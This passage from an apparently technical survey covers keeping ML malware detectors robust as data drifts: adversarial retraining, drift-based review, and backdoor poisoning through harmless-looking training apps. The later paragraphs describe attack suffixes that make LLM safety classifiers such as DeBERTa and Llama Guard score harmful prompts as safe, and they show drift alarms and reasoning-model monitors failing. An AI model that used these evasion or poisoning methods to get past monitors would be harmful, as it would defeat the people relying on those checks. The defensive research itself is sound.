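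McFadden and colleagues found that robustness can carry over between attacks that search in different ways but make the same kinds of change. After they trained Android detectors against their own attack, that attack succeeded 9.9% of the time with full access to the detector, and an older attack that transplants the same pieces of code succeeded 16.3% of the time. When they trained with only half of the pieces, their attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using that half and 91.3% using all of them. A defence therefore needs to cover the changes that attackers can make, and to be extended when they find new ones.

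### Updating and reviewing when attackers adapt

Ordinary updates can undo adversarial training, so McFadden and colleagues also attacked each month's newly collected malware and added the altered versions to the update. Over three years, an attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% when updates contained only ordinary apps. Average F1 was almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.50. Of the repairs in these studies, this is the most promising for an ageing detector, but the attackers had learned their method during the training period and did not learn a new one as the detector changed.

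Frequent updates might also protect a detector by making an attacker's knowledge out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this with three intrusion detectors that retrained every day. Attacks built with full knowledge of the current model cut accuracy from over 99% to between 15% and 84%. The same attacks left the next day's models with at least 93% accuracy, even though the retraining data contained no altered traffic.

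The experiments did not include attacks rebuilt against the retrained models, so the results show only that old attacks can stop working after retraining. It is also surprising that the linear detector's accuracy returned from 15% to exactly its original 99.8% for all three attacks, because a linear model retrained on overlapping data would normally keep similar weights and so remain vulnerable to similar changes.

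The Android experiments suggest the opposite. McFadden and colleagues' attack, which is developed on a stand-in for the real detector, succeeded 96.6% of the time whether the two detectors were trained on data from the same year or different years. Malware altered in advance to fool the stand-in got past the real detector 59.4% of the time in both cases. An app store therefore shouldn't count on a detector update to make attackers start again.

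Human review can catch attacks that the detector misses, if the right apps reach the reviewers. *DRMD* (2025) points out that the methods for choosing which apps to reject and which to label are similar enough to be interchangeable. An analyst's verdict on a rejected app can therefore also serve as a training label.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks that had to get past such a review. A malware classifier labeled each program, and analysts examined the 500 that looked most unlike the training data. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the malware was not among those 500.

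The result depended on how the drift detector measured unfamiliarity. CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of the nearest known class. When Yang and colleagues made already large alterations to malware even larger, the attack succeeded less often against CADE, because the malware no longer resembled any known class. Transcendent used the distance to a decision boundary in this test, and large alterations did not register as unfamiliar in the same way.

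In the one-number model, if benign apps centre on −2 and the boundary is at 0, malware that an attacker has moved to −6 is far on the benign side, so a rule based on distance from the boundary treats it as a typical benign app. A rule like CADE's, based on distance from the benign centre, can flag it because it is 4 away from that centre, where there are few real apps. An attacker who knows about the review can aim for −2 instead, so CADE's kind of rule helps more against careless attacks than careful ones.

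Retraining on recent data gives attackers another way to attack the classifier. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs and uploads them where the store collects training data. The programs are correctly labeled, but the classifier can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of benign software. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware. Adding more of the harmless programs sometimes made the attack less successful against CADE, because CADE learned to separate programs with the pattern from other benign ones.

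Another way to choose cases for review is to compare two classifiers. In Leong's test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacked prompts that a DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe. An attacker who targets both classifiers can weaken this check. In a test on two closely related classifiers, an attacker with full access to both got them both to score the prompt as safe in 11 of 20 cases.

### Choosing a repair

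An engineer can use the diagnosis to choose what to try first, and will often need more than one of these repairs:

| What the measurements show | What to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only malware's share has changed | Set a new threshold using attacked data | Attack success, and the share of malware in a random labelled sample |
| Familiar kinds of app have become more or less common | Reweight the old data if the detector is too simple to fit every kind | Effective sample size, and robust accuracy on new apps |
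| Many new apps are unlike any in the old data | Label some and add them to training, and send others to review | Errors on the unfamiliar apps alone |
| The store has changed its rules | Relabel old apps and retrain | Detection of what now counts as malware |
| Malware itself has changed | Label new apps, some of them at random | Attack success as well as detection |
| Attacks succeed more often, but less often against a newly trained detector | Retrain, with altered malware in the training data | Other attacks and larger budgets |
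| Attacks succeed just as often against a newly trained detector | Train against attacks, or find features that are harder to change | False alarms and detection without an attack |
| Attackers keep changing methods | Update regularly, keep examples of old methods, and review unusual apps | Attacks rebuilt against each new version |

### Signs that a repair has failed

After a repair, the engineer should rerun the same attack method from the original malware, with the same access and number of queries as before. If the detector now catches the old altered apps but misses new ones produced by this attack, the repair has only blocked those particular old apps.

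A better average can also hide new weaknesses. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 malicious apps, and the old detector catches 700 of them while the new one catches 750. The new detector may catch 110 that the old one missed but miss 60 that the old one caught. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls such losses negative flips and found them in image classifiers even when an update had improved both accuracy and robustness. It proposes continuing adversarial training while requiring the new model to stay robust on the altered inputs that the old one got right. A store can look for negative flips by running both detectors on the same altered apps.

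The absence of a drift alarm is poor evidence that a repair has worked. Leong tested an alarm that detects changes in a classifier's scores, using 22 prompts with suffixes that made DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacked prompts scored about the same as harmless ones. Llama Guard scored the same prompts as more dangerous than usual, and its alarm went off in 14 of 40 runs. Frequent alarms can be just as uninformative. When Leong mixed several kinds of harmless prompt, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until the alarm was recalibrated on similar traffic.

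An operator who adds a language model as a second monitor should check that it returns valid scores. Some models reason at length before giving a score, and Leong found that three of them returned no valid scores for 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens (word fragments). The software recorded a default score each time. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of a set of harmless prompts, and about 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with attack suffixes. A limit that works on harmless test prompts can therefore fail on attacks, and the operator should count every empty answer as a monitor failure.
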